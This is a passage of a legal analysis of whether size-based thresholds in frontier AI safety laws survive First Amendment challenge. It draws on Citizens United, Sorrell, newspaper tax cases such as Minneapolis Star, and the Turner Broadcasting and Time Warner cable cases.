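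Citizens United left in place at least one special rule for corporations, the ban on corporate contributions, according to the Federal Election Commission's (FEC) summary of the ruling.

### Why the disclosure duties survived

Citizens United also challenged two disclosure requirements, which the Court upheld 8–1, with Justice Thomas dissenting. A televised election message paid for by anyone other than a candidate had to show the payer's name for at least four seconds. Anyone who spent more than $10,000 a year on such messages had to file a report naming the spender and certain donors.

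The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", a test from election law that is easier to pass than strict scrutiny. It requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. The Court found that helping voters know who was speaking was important enough. It explained that disclosure may burden speakers but does not stop anyone from speaking, and that it is less restrictive than a ban. It added that Congress may require lobbyists to register even though it could not ban lobbying.

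Citizens United objected that the law required the four-second statement in broadcasts but not in print or online. The Court rejected this argument, as it had in an earlier case, so under this test a disclosure law need not cover every speaker or medium that raises the same problem. An organisation could still be exempt if it showed a reasonable probability that naming its donors would expose them to threats or reprisals. Citizens United had disclosed its donors for years and could not identify any threats or reprisals against them.

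In Citizens United, the majority objected to distinctions among speakers but still upheld disclosure requirements. A state defending a frontier AI law may want to rely on that holding and its $10,000 threshold, but nobody asked the Court to rule on the threshold. The required reports also mostly identify who paid for speech that the spender had already chosen to make, whereas an AI developer must describe its own safety practices whether or not it wanted to speak.

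### Justice Stevens on distinctions among speakers

Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Sotomayor, rejected the idea that governments may not distinguish among speakers. He pointed out that the law routinely limits the speech of students, prisoners, soldiers, foreigners and government employees. The majority had said that its precedents on such groups concerned only the working of government institutions. Stevens found this implausible and replied that running elections is also a government function.

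Stevens also thought the majority's principle was too broad. Taken literally, it would have given "Tokyo Rose", the name American troops used for Japan's wartime radio propagandists, the same protection as an Allied commander. The majority partly conceded the point about foreigners by leaving open whether Congress could limit foreign influence on elections. Stevens added that the disclosure rules the majority upheld rest on the idea that the speaker's identity matters.

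Stevens's examples show that the majority's language cannot be a complete statement of the law. They give an AI law limited support, however, because they involve speakers such as soldiers and government employees, and a frontier developer is neither. Stevens also argued that distinguishing corporations from everyone else carries little risk of favouritism because it treats all corporations as a class. The AI laws' upper tier probably contains between five and ten companies, so a challenger could use the same reasoning to argue that these laws carry a greater risk.

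Justice Sotomayor's votes suggest that a judge can accept one of the two decisions without accepting the other. She joined Justice Stevens's dissent in *Citizens United* but voted with the majority against Vermont in *Sorrell* a year later. A judge can think that a legislature may treat corporations differently as a class and still object when it disadvantages one side of a debate.

### The argument against an AI threshold

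The strongest case that a challenger can build from the two decisions has six steps:

1. A safety framework or a summary of risk assessments is speech. *Sorrell* treats creating and sharing information as speech, even if the motive is commercial.
2. A duty to publish such a document burdens speech, and the Court reviews content-based burdens as strictly as bans.
3. The thresholds place this burden on a few developers and let their rivals stay silent about the same danger.
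4. Under *Citizens United*, a government may not prefer some speakers to others, even without a plan to control content, and may not use wealth as its reason. The revenue threshold measures wealth.
5. The heaviest duties concern a topic that the state has chosen, catastrophic risk. The law is therefore both content-based and speaker-based, as Vermont's was.
6. A court should apply strict scrutiny, but the law would fail even the commercial-speech test. Exempting an equally dangerous model because its developer earns less does not fit the aim of preventing catastrophes, just as Vermont's exceptions did not fit the aim of privacy.

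The argument is fairly secure in claiming that the documents are speech and that a duty to publish them burdens that speech. It is weaker on who must speak. In *Citizens United*, the Court condemned laws that let some people speak and silence others. A compute or revenue threshold in an AI law silences nobody. Alder, the large frontier developer in the earlier example, objects to having to say more than Birch, but it may say anything about its model that Birch may say, provided it is not misleading.

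This difference also affects how far the reasoning in *Sorrell* applies. The Court distrusted Vermont because the state wanted doctors to hear less from one side. A publication duty gives the public more information, and the developer remains free to argue that its model is safe. A challenger would reply that forced speech can also tilt a debate. If only the largest developers have to discuss how their products might kill people, customers may conclude that only those products are dangerous. The Supreme Court has taken such objections seriously in compelled-speech cases such as *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which a disclosure duty fell on a narrow group of clinics, but neither *Sorrell* nor *Citizens United* supports them.

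The claim about wealth also reads *Citizens United* too broadly. In that case, which concerned equalizing influence over elections, the Court rejected wealth as a reason to limit political speech. California's legislators gave a different reason for the revenue threshold, which was to spare small companies the cost of compliance. The Court also relied on *Davis v. Federal Election Commission* (2008), which is closer to a size-threshold case because it struck down a rule that let a candidate accept larger contributions once an opponent had spent enough personal money. But the opponent triggered that rule by spending more on campaign speech, while the AI laws count revenue from anything that a company or its affiliates sell.

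### Does either holding cover a line drawn by size alone?

The laws in both cases burdened certain kinds of messages from certain kinds of speakers. The table compares those laws with the AI laws.

| | Vermont's law | Federal election ban | AI thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on speech | Made sales pitches less effective | Made certain election messages a crime | Require safety documents |
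| Who bore the burden | Drug manufacturers and data companies | Corporations and unions, with an exception for the media | Developers above the thresholds |
| Who was free of it | Researchers, insurers and the state | Individuals, unincorporated groups and media companies | Developers below the thresholds |
| Could a speaker avoid it by changing the message? | Yes, by using the records for research | Yes, by leaving candidates out | No |
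| Reason for choosing these speakers | Their message conflicted with state goals | Corporate money might distort or corrupt elections | Larger models may be more dangerous; smaller companies have less to spend on compliance |

The cases differ most clearly in whether a speaker can change how the law treats it by changing its message. A manufacturer that used prescription records to study side effects could have fallen within Vermont's research exception. Citizens United could have broadcast a film about logging the day before an election if the film mentioned no candidate. A large frontier developer stays in the upper tier whether it praises regulation, attacks it or says nothing.

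The developers above the thresholds also share no common message. Detailers almost always promoted brand-name drugs, so burdening detailers burdened speech in favor of those drugs. Large AI developers disagree in public about regulation, and Anthropic supported California's bill. A size threshold could still target a message, and *Sorrell* would be a close precedent if a legislature declared that the largest developers' reassuring statements conflicted with its safety goals and then set the threshold just below those developers. The known history of California's $500 million figure shows bargaining and concern about small companies, which falls short of showing that the figure was chosen to target a message.

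A challenger's best argument rests on the passage in *Citizens United* about preferred speakers, because it does not require that a distinction between speakers be linked to a message. The Court also said that an earlier decision protecting corporate speech had not rested on viewpoint discrimination. But the passage is about a government taking the right to speak from some and giving it to others, and the Court limited its conclusion to political speech. Extending it to a publication duty that depends on a company's size would be a new step, which neither *Sorrell* nor *Citizens United* requires.

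A duty to discuss catastrophic risk could count as content-based even if it applied to every developer. Removing the thresholds would end the unequal treatment but force more companies to speak, which makes it an awkward remedy for a challenger who argues that the law requires too much speech.

The sixth step's comparison between an AI law's exemptions and Vermont's is harder to dismiss. *Sorrell* shows that a law can fail under intermediate review if its exceptions contradict its purpose. Vermont claimed to protect privacy while allowing almost everyone to see the records. An AI law would have the same defect if many exempt models were as dangerous as the covered ones. Deciding whether they are requires evidence from outside the two opinions.

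### How far does the principle reach?

Scholars disagree about whether *Citizens United* created a general rule against speaker discrimination. The law professor Michael Kagan, in *Speaker Discrimination* (2017), reads the decision as adding a new principle to free speech law, separate from the better-known disputes about corporations and money in elections. Courts had previously concentrated on what people said and where they said it. In Kagan's view, they must now also ask whether the government is discriminating by the speaker's identity.

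Michael Kagan would use the principle to limit rules that depend on where people speak, such as those that let schools punish students for off-campus speech. *Silenced on Campus*, an article on public universities, also applies the principle outside elections. If courts followed this reading, a developer could object to an AI threshold without proving that it favoured any message. The developer would still have to persuade them that annual revenue is part of a speaker's identity in the way that being a student is. Kagan treats it as an open question why a speaker's identity should matter in addition to what the speaker says.

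*Content Under Pressure* (2022), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, supports a narrower view. It argues that courts call content neutrality a foundation of free speech but regularly uphold laws that classify speech by content. They consistently refuse to let the government punish speakers for their positions. If viewpoint is what matters, *Sorrell* was an easy case, because Vermont had taken a side. AI thresholds would be fairly safe, since they apply equally to developers who fear catastrophe and those who think the fear is absurd.

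The disagreement stems from different views of what free speech is for. Sullivan (2010), in *Two Concepts of Freedom of Speech*, argued that both sides in *Citizens United* were committed to free speech but understood it differently. As quoted in *Imagining an Antisubordinating First Amendment*, she called the result a triumph of the libertarian vision over the egalitarian one. A judge with the libertarian view distrusts any government decision about who should carry a burden on speech, while one with the egalitarian view is more willing to let a legislature treat powerful speakers differently. *Imagining an Antisubordinating First Amendment* also cites the law professor Tabatha Abu El-Haj, who warns that the libertarian approach threatens the state's ability to regulate at all, a worry Breyer shared in *Sorrell*.

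The broadest reading is hard to reconcile with *TikTok*, where the Court repeated the warning from *Citizens United* but still applied only intermediate scrutiny. A challenger to an AI threshold would therefore need to show that the state has no reason for the distinction other than what developers say, or that its stated reason is a pretext.

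## Is a law suspect because it falls on only a few companies?

A challenger who cannot show that a state dislikes its message can rely on older cases, most of them about taxes on newspapers and magazines. In these cases, the Supreme Court held that a size exemption can make a law unconstitutional, even if legislators meant no harm, because it puts the burden on only a few speakers. These cases are useful against a frontier AI law, since its upper tier probably contains only five to ten companies.

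### Two taxes on large newspapers

In 1934, Louisiana imposed a 2% tax on the advertising revenue of publications with a circulation of more than 20,000 copies a week. Nine publishers, with 13 newspapers between them, had to pay. The tax did not apply to 120 weeklies or to four competing dailies with slightly lower circulations.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Louisiana's newspaper tax in *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936). It compared the tax to the duties Britain had placed on newspapers from 1712, which critics called "taxes on knowledge". It also found the form of the tax suspicious, because a newspaper's liability depended on its circulation rather than how much advertising it carried. The Court concluded that Louisiana wanted to penalise a selected group of newspapers.

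The politics of the time supported that conclusion, although the opinion did not mention them. All but one of the large papers had opposed Senator Huey Long, and Long and the governor sent legislators a circular that called the measure "a tax on lying". Lawyers later disagreed about whether Louisiana lost because of its motive or because of the tax's design.

The Supreme Court settled the question in *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota did not charge sales tax on newspapers, but from 1971 it taxed the paper and ink used to make them. In 1974 it exempted the first $100,000 of paper and ink a publication used each year. At the 4% rate, a newspaper that used $150,000 worth owed $2,000, and one that used $90,000 worth owed nothing.

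After the exemption, 11 publishers paid the tax in 1974. They produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers. The company that owned the *Minneapolis Star* and the *Tribune* paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected. In 1975, 13 publishers paid the tax.

The Court found no sign of a hostile motive apart from the structure of the tax, but still held the tax unconstitutional for two reasons. Minnesota had singled out the press, since no other industry paid a tax like this one, and it had designed the exemption so that only a handful of newspapers paid. Eight of the nine justices accepted the second reason, and Justice White thought it was enough by itself to decide the case.

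Justice Rehnquist dissented because he thought the tax saved the newspapers money. He calculated that an ordinary sales tax would have cost the Minneapolis company about $1.86 million in 1974, three times what it paid. The majority replied that a state able to tax a few papers separately could raise their rate later, and that courts are bad at comparing the burdens of different taxes. A state therefore could not defend an AI law solely by arguing that large developers can comply cheaply.

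### Why a small group worried the Court

Part of the Court's explanation was that political opposition restrains general taxes. A legislature that raised a general sales tax to hurt its critics would also hurt every shop in the state, and the shopkeepers would fight back. Their opposition protects newspapers even if no court intervenes. But if the legislature doubles a tax that only 11 publishers pay, hardly anyone else has a reason to object. Even without an increase, publishers may soften their coverage because they know the legislature could raise the tax.

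The Court therefore required Minnesota to show a compelling interest that it could not achieve without treating the press differently. This requirement would not apply if some special characteristic of the press justified the difference, and the Court later used that exception in *Turner* and *TikTok*.

Minnesota said its exemption was fair because large publications impose more social costs and can better afford to pay. The Court doubted the second claim because Minnesota gave no comparable relief to small businesses outside the press. It held that no interest the state had suggested could justify the scheme, though it did not discuss social costs separately. Because so few publications paid the tax, the Court thought it looked more like a penalty on the largest newspapers than an attempt to help struggling ones.

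The Supreme Court had upheld an earlier size exemption, in *Mabee v. White Plains Publishing Co.* (1946), because it treated small newspapers like neighbouring businesses. The federal Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets minimum wages and overtime pay, exempted weekly and semiweekly newspapers with a circulation of less than 3,000, mostly within their home county. A daily in White Plains, New York, with a circulation of about 10,000, complained that this discriminated against larger papers. But the Act applied to business in general, and the congressman who proposed the exemption had pointed out that the butcher and the baker on either side of a small print shop were already exempt.

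### From one magazine to a hundred cable systems

Arkansas charged sales tax on most goods but exempted newspapers, as well as magazines about religion, sports, trades and professions. The *Arkansas Times*, a general-interest monthly with a circulation of about 28,000, had to pay. Its publisher said it was the only magazine in the state that paid, while the state counted three. In *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987), the Supreme Court said the difference did not matter because either way the tax fell on a limited group. It applied strict scrutiny and struck down the tax on the magazine, again without evidence of a hostile motive.

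*Ragland* is a weaker precedent for AI thresholds than the Minnesota case because Arkansas's tax exemption also depended on what a magazine wrote about. But it helps a challenger establish the right to sue. Arkansas argued that the publisher had no such right, since ending the other magazines' exemption would not lower its own tax bill. The Court rejected that argument because it would shield underinclusive laws from challenge. A large AI developer could therefore challenge its rivals' exemption even though a court might fix the inequality by extending the publication requirement to them.

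Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, called the exemption a subsidy. He argued that a state does not restrict a magazine by declining to subsidise it, and that a 4% tax would not stop anyone from publishing.

Four years later, part of Scalia's reasoning prevailed in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leathers v. Medlock* (1991). Arkansas had extended its sales tax to cable television in 1987 while leaving newspapers, many magazines and, until 1989, satellite television untaxed. About 100 cable systems had to pay. The Court held 7–2 that this did not violate the First Amendment. It said a tax that treats speakers differently is suspect if it singles out the press, targets a small group or depends on content, and that this tax did none of those things.

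In *Leathers*, the Court also gave a different explanation of the danger of burdening only a few speakers. Such a burden may fall on only a limited range of views and so distort public debate, much as a content-based law would. The Court saw no such danger in a tax on 100 operators with varied programmes. It concluded that taxing speakers differently raises no First Amendment problem unless the tax is aimed at particular ideas or threatens to suppress them.

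Justice Marshall, who had written *Ragland*, dissented. He complained that the majority had not identified the "magic number" between three and 100 at which unequal treatment becomes acceptable. He also thought the total number of operators was the wrong measure, because most towns had only one, so the tax might burden a single speaker in any one place. He added that a legislature might tax a new medium because its older competitors had asked for the tax.

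### A law that reached one owner

A federal appeals court applied similar reasoning outside taxation in *News America Publishing, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1988). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) generally barred a company from owning a daily newspaper and a television station in the same community, but granted temporary waivers. In December 1987, Congress barred the FCC from extending any "current" waiver, using 18 words added to a 471-page spending law. Rupert Murdoch's company held the only two, for New York and Boston. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Voids Bill Singling Out Murdoch*, Murdoch said the law was meant to silence the *Boston Herald*'s criticism of Senator Edward Kennedy.

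Judge Williams, who wrote the opinion, did not decide whether that was true. He wrote that the law struck at Murdoch "with the precision of a laser beam" and that this called for a stricter test than rationality. He saw no need to say how much stricter, because the law did so little for its stated purpose. The FCC said Congress wanted to stop temporary waivers from becoming permanent. But if Murdoch had sold the Boston station to the *Boston Globe*, the *Globe* could have asked for a new waiver and then for an extension.

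Judge Robinson, dissenting, thought Congress could deal with the immediate threat first. He also gave weight to the ownership rule's purpose of giving the public more independent sources of information. A state could make a similar point about a law that requires AI companies to publish what they know about danger.

The table shows how the number of burdened speakers compares across the five cases.

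| Case | What decided who was burdened | Who was burdened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Grosjean* (1936) | Circulation above 20,000 a week | 9 publishers with 13 newspapers | Struck down |
| *Minneapolis Star* (1983) | More than $100,000 of paper and ink a year | 11 publishers in 1974, 13 in 1975 | Struck down |
| *Ragland* (1987) | Subject matter | 1 to 3 magazines | Struck down |
| *News America* (1988) | Holding a waiver on a certain date | 1 owner | Struck down |
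| *Leathers* (1991) | Type of medium | About 100 cable systems | Upheld |

A size exemption can therefore be unconstitutional without proof of a hostile motive if it leaves a burden on only a few speakers. A law that covers a wide class is safer, and so is a size exemption within a law that covers business generally. The cases set no cutoff between a few speakers and many, but the laws struck down burdened 13 or fewer, and those upheld burdened about 100 or more. Three years after *Leathers*, the Court distinguished the tax cases in *Turner*, where the rules covered almost every cable system in the country.

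### The case for treating AI developers like the newspapers

If five to ten companies belong to the upper tier, they are a smaller group than the publishers Minnesota taxed in *Minneapolis Star*. A state could also easily burden them further without upsetting anyone else, and New York's regulator may be able to add publication duties on its own. A company that expects more such rules might hesitate to criticise the officials who write them, which is the effect the Court feared in that case.

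The states also defend their thresholds with arguments like the two Minnesota made in the case it lost. They justify the compute threshold by social cost and the revenue threshold by ability to pay.

In some ways, the AI laws are harder to defend than the taxes were:

- Minnesota's tax rose gradually above its exemption, so a paper just over the line owed a few dollars. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on all the duties of the upper tier.
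- The taxes took money from speakers, while the AI laws make developers publish statements on a subject that the state has chosen.
- The Court was lenient in *Leathers* partly because legislatures have especially broad freedom to draw distinctions in tax law. A state that requires a safety framework is not using its power to tax.

States will point out that any company can become a large frontier developer by training a big enough model and earning enough. The law in *News America*, by contrast, burdened only those who held a waiver on one particular day, so no other company could join Murdoch in that group. This difference makes it harder to argue that a state legislature had a particular company in mind. But Minnesota's tax would also have eventually reached any newspaper that grew enough, and the Court did not count that in the state's favor.

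The opinions give little support to another argument states might make, that companies as rich as Google and Meta hardly need a court to protect them from a legislature. The Minneapolis company was the largest taxpayer in its group, but the Court asked whether enough other people shared the burden, not how much influence the company had.

### Are AI developers the press?

A stronger reply is that the states regulate AI developers as makers of a product. A tax on only the ten largest carmakers might be unfair, but few people would call it a threat to free debate. In *Grosjean* and *Minneapolis Star*, the Court relied heavily on newspapers' role as a check on government and on the long history of governments taxing them to keep them quiet. There is no comparable history with frontier developers.

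The opinions support this reply for laws that require companies to act. Even newspapers must obey antitrust and labour laws, and the Court said in *Mabee* that the press has no special immunity from laws that apply to business in general. *Arcara v. Cloud Books, Inc* concerned the closing of a bookstore because of illegal sex on the premises. Justice O'Connor wrote in that case that it would be absurd to apply the First Amendment to every official act that might inhibit speech, such as arresting a newscaster for a traffic offence. She added that the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop because it sold indecent books. By her reasoning, a state could probably require only the largest developers to hire an auditor or set up a channel for anonymous warnings from staff.

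According to the majority opinion in that case, as quoted by Wikipedia, a law about conduct still needs First Amendment review if it has "the inevitable effect of singling out those engaged in expressive activity", as Minnesota's tax did. Paper and ink are ordinary goods, but only publishers paid a special tax for using them. A challenger could make the same argument about computing power if a court agreed that training a language model is an expressive activity, a question not settled in any of these opinions.

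For duties to publish, the challenger doesn't need to win that argument, because a safety framework is probably speech whoever writes it. The Court in *Leathers* also described the concern as laws that single out a small group of "speakers", a broader term than the press. But that case was about cable television, and the Court considered much of what cable operators do to be part of the press, so applying the rule to a software company would extend it.

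### Could the state have burdened everyone instead?

The best reply comes from the reason Minnesota's revenue argument failed. The Court accepted that raising revenue is critical to any government, but Minnesota could have raised the same money by taxing businesses generally, since revenue from a hardware shop is as useful to the treasury as revenue from a newspaper.

If only very large models can help someone build a biological weapon, requiring safety frameworks from a thousand companies with smaller models, such as translation models, would create paperwork without reducing that risk. The state could then justify regulating only a few companies by pointing to a special characteristic of those companies, a justification that Minnesota lacked.

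Even Marshall's dissent in *Leathers* would have allowed a selective tax on cable if it had a clear link to a special characteristic of the medium. He noted that cable operators already paid a separate fee for running their lines through public land, and he rejected Arkansas's tax because the state sought only revenue. The same reasoning fits *News America*, where the law failed because everyone outside the burdened class could do what Congress said it wanted to prevent.

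This reply depends on whether the danger exists only above 10^26 operations, and it is a much weaker defense of the revenue threshold. Alder and Birch, the two invented companies with equally capable models, present the same risk, but only Alder must publish a framework. The state exempts Birch because of the cost of compliance, and court opinions are divided on that reason. *Mabee* supports an exemption that treats a small publisher like other small businesses, while *Minneapolis Star* rejects one that a state offers only to the speakers it has singled out. A state would therefore have a stronger defense if it could show that its other safety or disclosure laws also exempt smaller companies.

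The argument that a law is suspect because it covers few companies may weaken as computing gets cheaper and more companies join the upper tier. If 50 companies had to publish frameworks, the law would look more like the cable tax. That prospect may not help the state much in an early challenge, because in *Minneapolis Star* the Court counted the publishers who had paid in the years in dispute, not those who might have paid later.

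## What did Turner Broadcasting allow?

A state defending an AI threshold would rely most heavily on *Turner Broadcasting*, a cable television case that reached the Supreme Court twice. In 1994 the Court held that Congress could favour broadcasters over cable companies without triggering strict scrutiny, and in 1997 it upheld the law. The law also put heavier duties on larger cable systems, but it only partly resembles an AI threshold because it exempted the smallest systems, while the AI laws exempt all but the largest developers.

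### The duty to carry local stations

In the early 1990s, cable operators owned the wires that ran into people's homes and chose which channels to carry. They bought most of those channels from programmers such as CNN and ESPN. The Cable Television Consumer Protection and Competition Act of 1992 required operators to set aside some channels for local broadcast stations, usually without charge. These "must-carry" rules reduced operators' control over their line-ups and left programmers with fewer channels to compete for.

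The U.S. Supreme Court's *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC* (1994) explains the economic reasoning behind the must-carry rules. Most towns had only one cable operator, because a second network would have cost too much to build. More than 60% of households with a television subscribed to cable, and most of them could no longer receive broadcasts through an antenna. Operators competed with local stations for advertising and often owned programmers, so they had a reason to drop the stations.

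Suppose a town has 100,000 households, 60,000 of them with cable. If the cable operator dropped a broadcast station, the station would lose most of those 60,000 households and have to rely on advertising aimed at the other 40,000. If the station then closed, the households without cable would lose a free channel, which Congress wanted to prevent.

### How the duties grew with size

The Act scaled the duties by a system's subscribers and channels:

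| Type of local station | Size of cable system | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Fewer than 300 subscribers | None |
| Commercial | More than 300 subscribers, up to 12 channels | Carry three stations |
| Commercial | More than 300 subscribers, more than 12 channels | Set aside up to a third of channels |
| Public | Up to 12 channels | Carry one station |
| Public | 13 to 36 channels | Carry one to three stations |
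| Public | More than 36 channels | Carry every station that asks |

A cable system with 60 channels had to offer up to 20 of them to commercial stations, but if only eight stations asked to be carried, it had to carry just those eight.

The Court used these tiers as evidence on two points but did not rule on whether the tiers themselves were justified. The cable companies complained that Congress had spared rival technologies, not that it had spared small cable systems.

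The Court noted that the number of channels a cable operator had to give up depended only on how many channels it had, so the operator could not reduce its duty by showing different programmes. The AI thresholds likewise depend on compute or revenue, so a developer cannot reduce its duties by changing what it says.

The Court also stressed that the rules applied to almost all cable systems in the country, "rather than just a select few", because only those with fewer than 300 subscribers were exempt. This weakens the states' case, because the upper tier of their AI laws covers only a handful of developers, whereas a law built like the Cable Act would exempt only the smallest.

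### Why the Court called the rules content-neutral

The cable companies argued that Congress had favoured broadcasters because it liked their programmes. They had some evidence, since in the Act's findings Congress praised broadcast stations as an important source of local news and public television as a source of education.

Five justices disagreed. Justice Kennedy, who later wrote *Citizens United* and *Sorrell*, pointed out that the rules helped every full-power local station, whether religious or secular, English or Spanish. The rules also burdened cable operators and programmers regardless of what they showed. An operator could drop a cable channel full of local programmes to make room for a broadcaster with hardly any. Kennedy read the praise for local news as an explanation of why broadcast television was worth saving, and he found that Congress's main purpose was to keep free television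 available, regardless of its content.

The Court said one part of the Act appeared to depend on content and left it for the lower court to consider. Under that part, some low-power stations could claim a channel only if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that they would meet local news needs that larger stations had neglected. A neutral rule in one part of a statute therefore does not protect a content-based rule in another. In an AI law, a court could find the thresholds neutral and still treat the duty to write about catastrophic risk as content-based.

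### The rule in three steps

The cable companies also argued that any law favouring some speakers over others needs strict scrutiny. The Court called this mistaken, and its reasoning amounts to a rule with three steps:

1. A distinction between speakers is not presumptively invalid, as long as it is not a subtle way of preferring certain content.
2. Strict scrutiny applies if the distinction reflects a preference for what the favoured speakers say, or an aversion to what the others say.
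3. A law may single out one medium, or some speakers within it, if a special characteristic of that medium justifies the different treatment.

Kennedy explained the second step with *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Court struck down a $1,000 limit on what a person could spend to support or oppose a candidate. The government had wanted to stop wealthy people from drowning out everyone else. That reason concerned the effect of their speech on voters, so the limit required strict scrutiny. Sparing small AI companies the cost of compliance is a different kind of reason, but *Buckley* would apply more directly if legislators said they wanted to reduce large developers' influence in the debate over AI.

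At the third step, the special characteristic was the cable operator's "bottleneck" power. The Court said a cable operator could silence competing speakers "with a mere flick of the switch", whereas a newspaper with a local monopoly cannot stop readers from buying a paper from another city. Congress had exempted rival systems that delivered television by microwave or through a shared satellite antenna on an apartment building, and these did not appear to have bottleneck power.

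The Court also cited the breadth of the rules as a reason not to apply strict scrutiny, contrasting them with the narrow tax in *Minneapolis Star*. It is unclear whether a law needs both a special characteristic and a broad reach to avoid strict scrutiny. The Court wrote that strict scrutiny is unwarranted when a special characteristic justifies the difference, which suggests that the characteristic alone is enough, but it rested its conclusion on both. *TikTok* also suggests that breadth is optional, since the law in that case named a single company. A state defending a very small upper tier would have to argue that breadth is not required.

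### What Turner leaves a state to prove

Passing all three steps does not end the case. The federal government had asked for rational-basis review, arguing that must-carry was just antitrust law for one industry. The Court refused because laws that single out the press, or part of it, always receive some heightened scrutiny. If a court extended that protection to AI developers, a state would still have to show that its law passes intermediate scrutiny.

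*Turner* also gives a state little help in defending what it requires developers to publish, though it gives much more in defending which developers must publish. Must-carry made cable operators transmit other people's programmes, but it did not make them say anything themselves. Viewers were unlikely to think that the operator agreed with a station, which had to identify itself at least once an hour. The Court distinguished such rules from laws that compel a particular message, which it said receive the same rigorous scrutiny as laws that suppress one. A large frontier developer must write its own safety framework and publish it under its own name.

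### Justice O'Connor's objection

Justice O'Connor wrote separately in 1994, joined by Justices Scalia and Ginsburg and, for most of her opinion, Justice Thomas. She agreed that a speaker-based law can avoid strict scrutiny if the government can genuinely justify it without referring to content, but she thought Congress had not done so. In her view, the statute's repeated praise for local news and educational programmes probably showed why Congress had passed it, and having a neutral reason as well did not make the law content-neutral. She compared must-carry to an order that every bookstore give a third of its shelves to nonprofit publishers.

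O'Connor also thought that a law singling out particular speakers, even if it never mentions content, is more dangerous than a general law because it lacks the political check that the Court described in the newspaper tax cases.

O'Connor would have struck down must-carry under intermediate scrutiny too, because it protected prosperous stations along with those in danger. Congress could have helped only the stations facing bankruptcy, or subsidized them. A developer could make the same complaint about the compute threshold if some models above it posed little danger. The complaint would not apply to the many dangerous models that a threshold might miss, because O'Connor objected that the law restricted too much speech, not too little.

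The four justices disagreed with the majority mostly about how to read Congress's findings. If a state's findings refer only to dangerous capabilities and compliance costs, a judge who shares O'Connor's approach would have less reason to be suspicious of which speakers the state chose to cover.

### The missing evidence

Even the justices who found must-carry neutral did not agree to uphold it in 1994. Kennedy, writing for four of them, said the government must show that the harms it fears are "real, not merely conjectural" and that the law will directly and materially reduce them.

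The government had relied on a 1988 FCC survey in which about 20% of cable systems reported having dropped or refused a local station at least once. Kennedy noted that the survey did not show when the systems had dropped the stations or whether they had later restored them. Nobody had shown that a station had gone bankrupt or cut its broadcasts as a result. The record also lacked findings on how many cable programmers would lose their channels because of must-carry. Kennedy sent the case back to the district court for more evidence.

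Justice Stevens thought the evidence was already sufficient. He argued that Congress could infer from the structure of the industry that cable operators would use their power, and that it need not wait until broadcasting was in its "death throes". He voted to send the case back only because the Court would otherwise have had no majority for any outcome. A state that wants to act before an AI catastrophe could use his argument, but the other justices in the majority wanted more proof.

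The case returned to the Supreme Court after the district court again ruled for the government, according to *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. FCC*, a summary by the free speech organisation FIRE. In March 1997, almost three years after its first decision, the Court issued *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), and this time it upheld must-carry. Kennedy again wrote the main opinion.

The larger record helped the government. The Court noted that the ten biggest cable companies had increased their share of subscribers from just under 42% in 1985 to nearly 54% in 1989. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari, Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. F.C.C* (Bohorquez and Campbell, 2001) later quoted these figures on behalf of consumer groups. The burden was also small, since about 94.5% of cable systems had not dropped any programming to comply.

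The law was neutral and had three years of congressional hearings and a further round of court evidence behind it, yet it survived intermediate scrutiny by only one vote, 5–4. O'Connor (1997), in *Turner Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, dissented again, with Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg.

### A limit based on size alone

The 1992 Act also told the FCC to set "reasonable limits" on the number of subscribers one cable company could reach nationwide. A separate provision limited the share of a system's channels that an operator could fill with programming in which it had a financial interest. Time Warner, one of the largest operators, challenged both provisions.

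The subscriber limit is a clearer test of size-based rules than must-carry, because it restricted companies by how many households they served and did not favour one medium over another. A district court struck it down because an operator at the limit could not use cable to speak to any more households.

The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision and upheld both provisions in *Time Warner Entertainment v. USA* (2000). Time Warner had argued that Congress was hostile to what large operators said, citing concern in a Senate report that a few media gatekeepers might "slant information according to their own biases" or refuse to carry unorthodox views.

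The court disagreed, in a passage that the Justice Department's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2000) quotes. It said Congress was worried about an operator preventing others from speaking, not about what the operator itself might say, and that Congress could want many speakers without favoring any particular one. The court therefore found the limit content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. It also accepted that a size limit could prevent abuses in advance, so the government would not have to prove each one under antitrust law.

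States can cite the decision as a federal appeals court ruling that a limit tied to a speaker's size can be neutral, even when legislators have complained about how large speakers might behave. But Time Warner challenged the statute before the court had considered any particular number, so it had to show that every possible limit, however generous, would be unconstitutional. The court also explained that size mattered because a company that controls most subscribers can keep a new channel off most screens. The link between an AI developer's revenue and the danger of its model is much weaker.

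### Why the FCC's numbers failed

A year later, the same court considered the numerical limits that the FCC had chosen. Judge Williams wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Time Warner Entertainment Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2001), "Constitutional authority to impose some limit is not authority to impose any limit imaginable."

The FCC had limited each company to 30% of the country's subscribers to cable, satellite and similar services. It reached that figure in several steps. A new channel needed about 15 million subscribers to survive, or roughly 20% of the market after rounding up. The FCC assumed that a channel would reach only half the subscribers of the companies that agreed to carry it. The channel therefore needed access to companies with 40% of the market:

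0.20 ÷ 0.50 = 0.40

The FCC wanted this 40% to remain open even if the two largest companies both refused the channel. With a limit of 30%, they could close off at most 60%:

1 − (2 × 0.30) = 0.40

The court found the weak point in the number 2. If only one company refused, a limit of 60% would leave the same opening:

1 − (1 × 0.60) = 0.40

The FCC thus needed a reason to plan for two refusals. It suggested that companies might collude, but had no evidence that they had or were likely to. It could only point out that collusion becomes less likely as the number of companies rises. The court replied that this is always true, so it cannot show where the limit should be. The FCC also wanted to guard against two companies refusing independently, but the court held that Congress had not authorised a limit for that purpose. The court sent the 30% limit back to the FCC.

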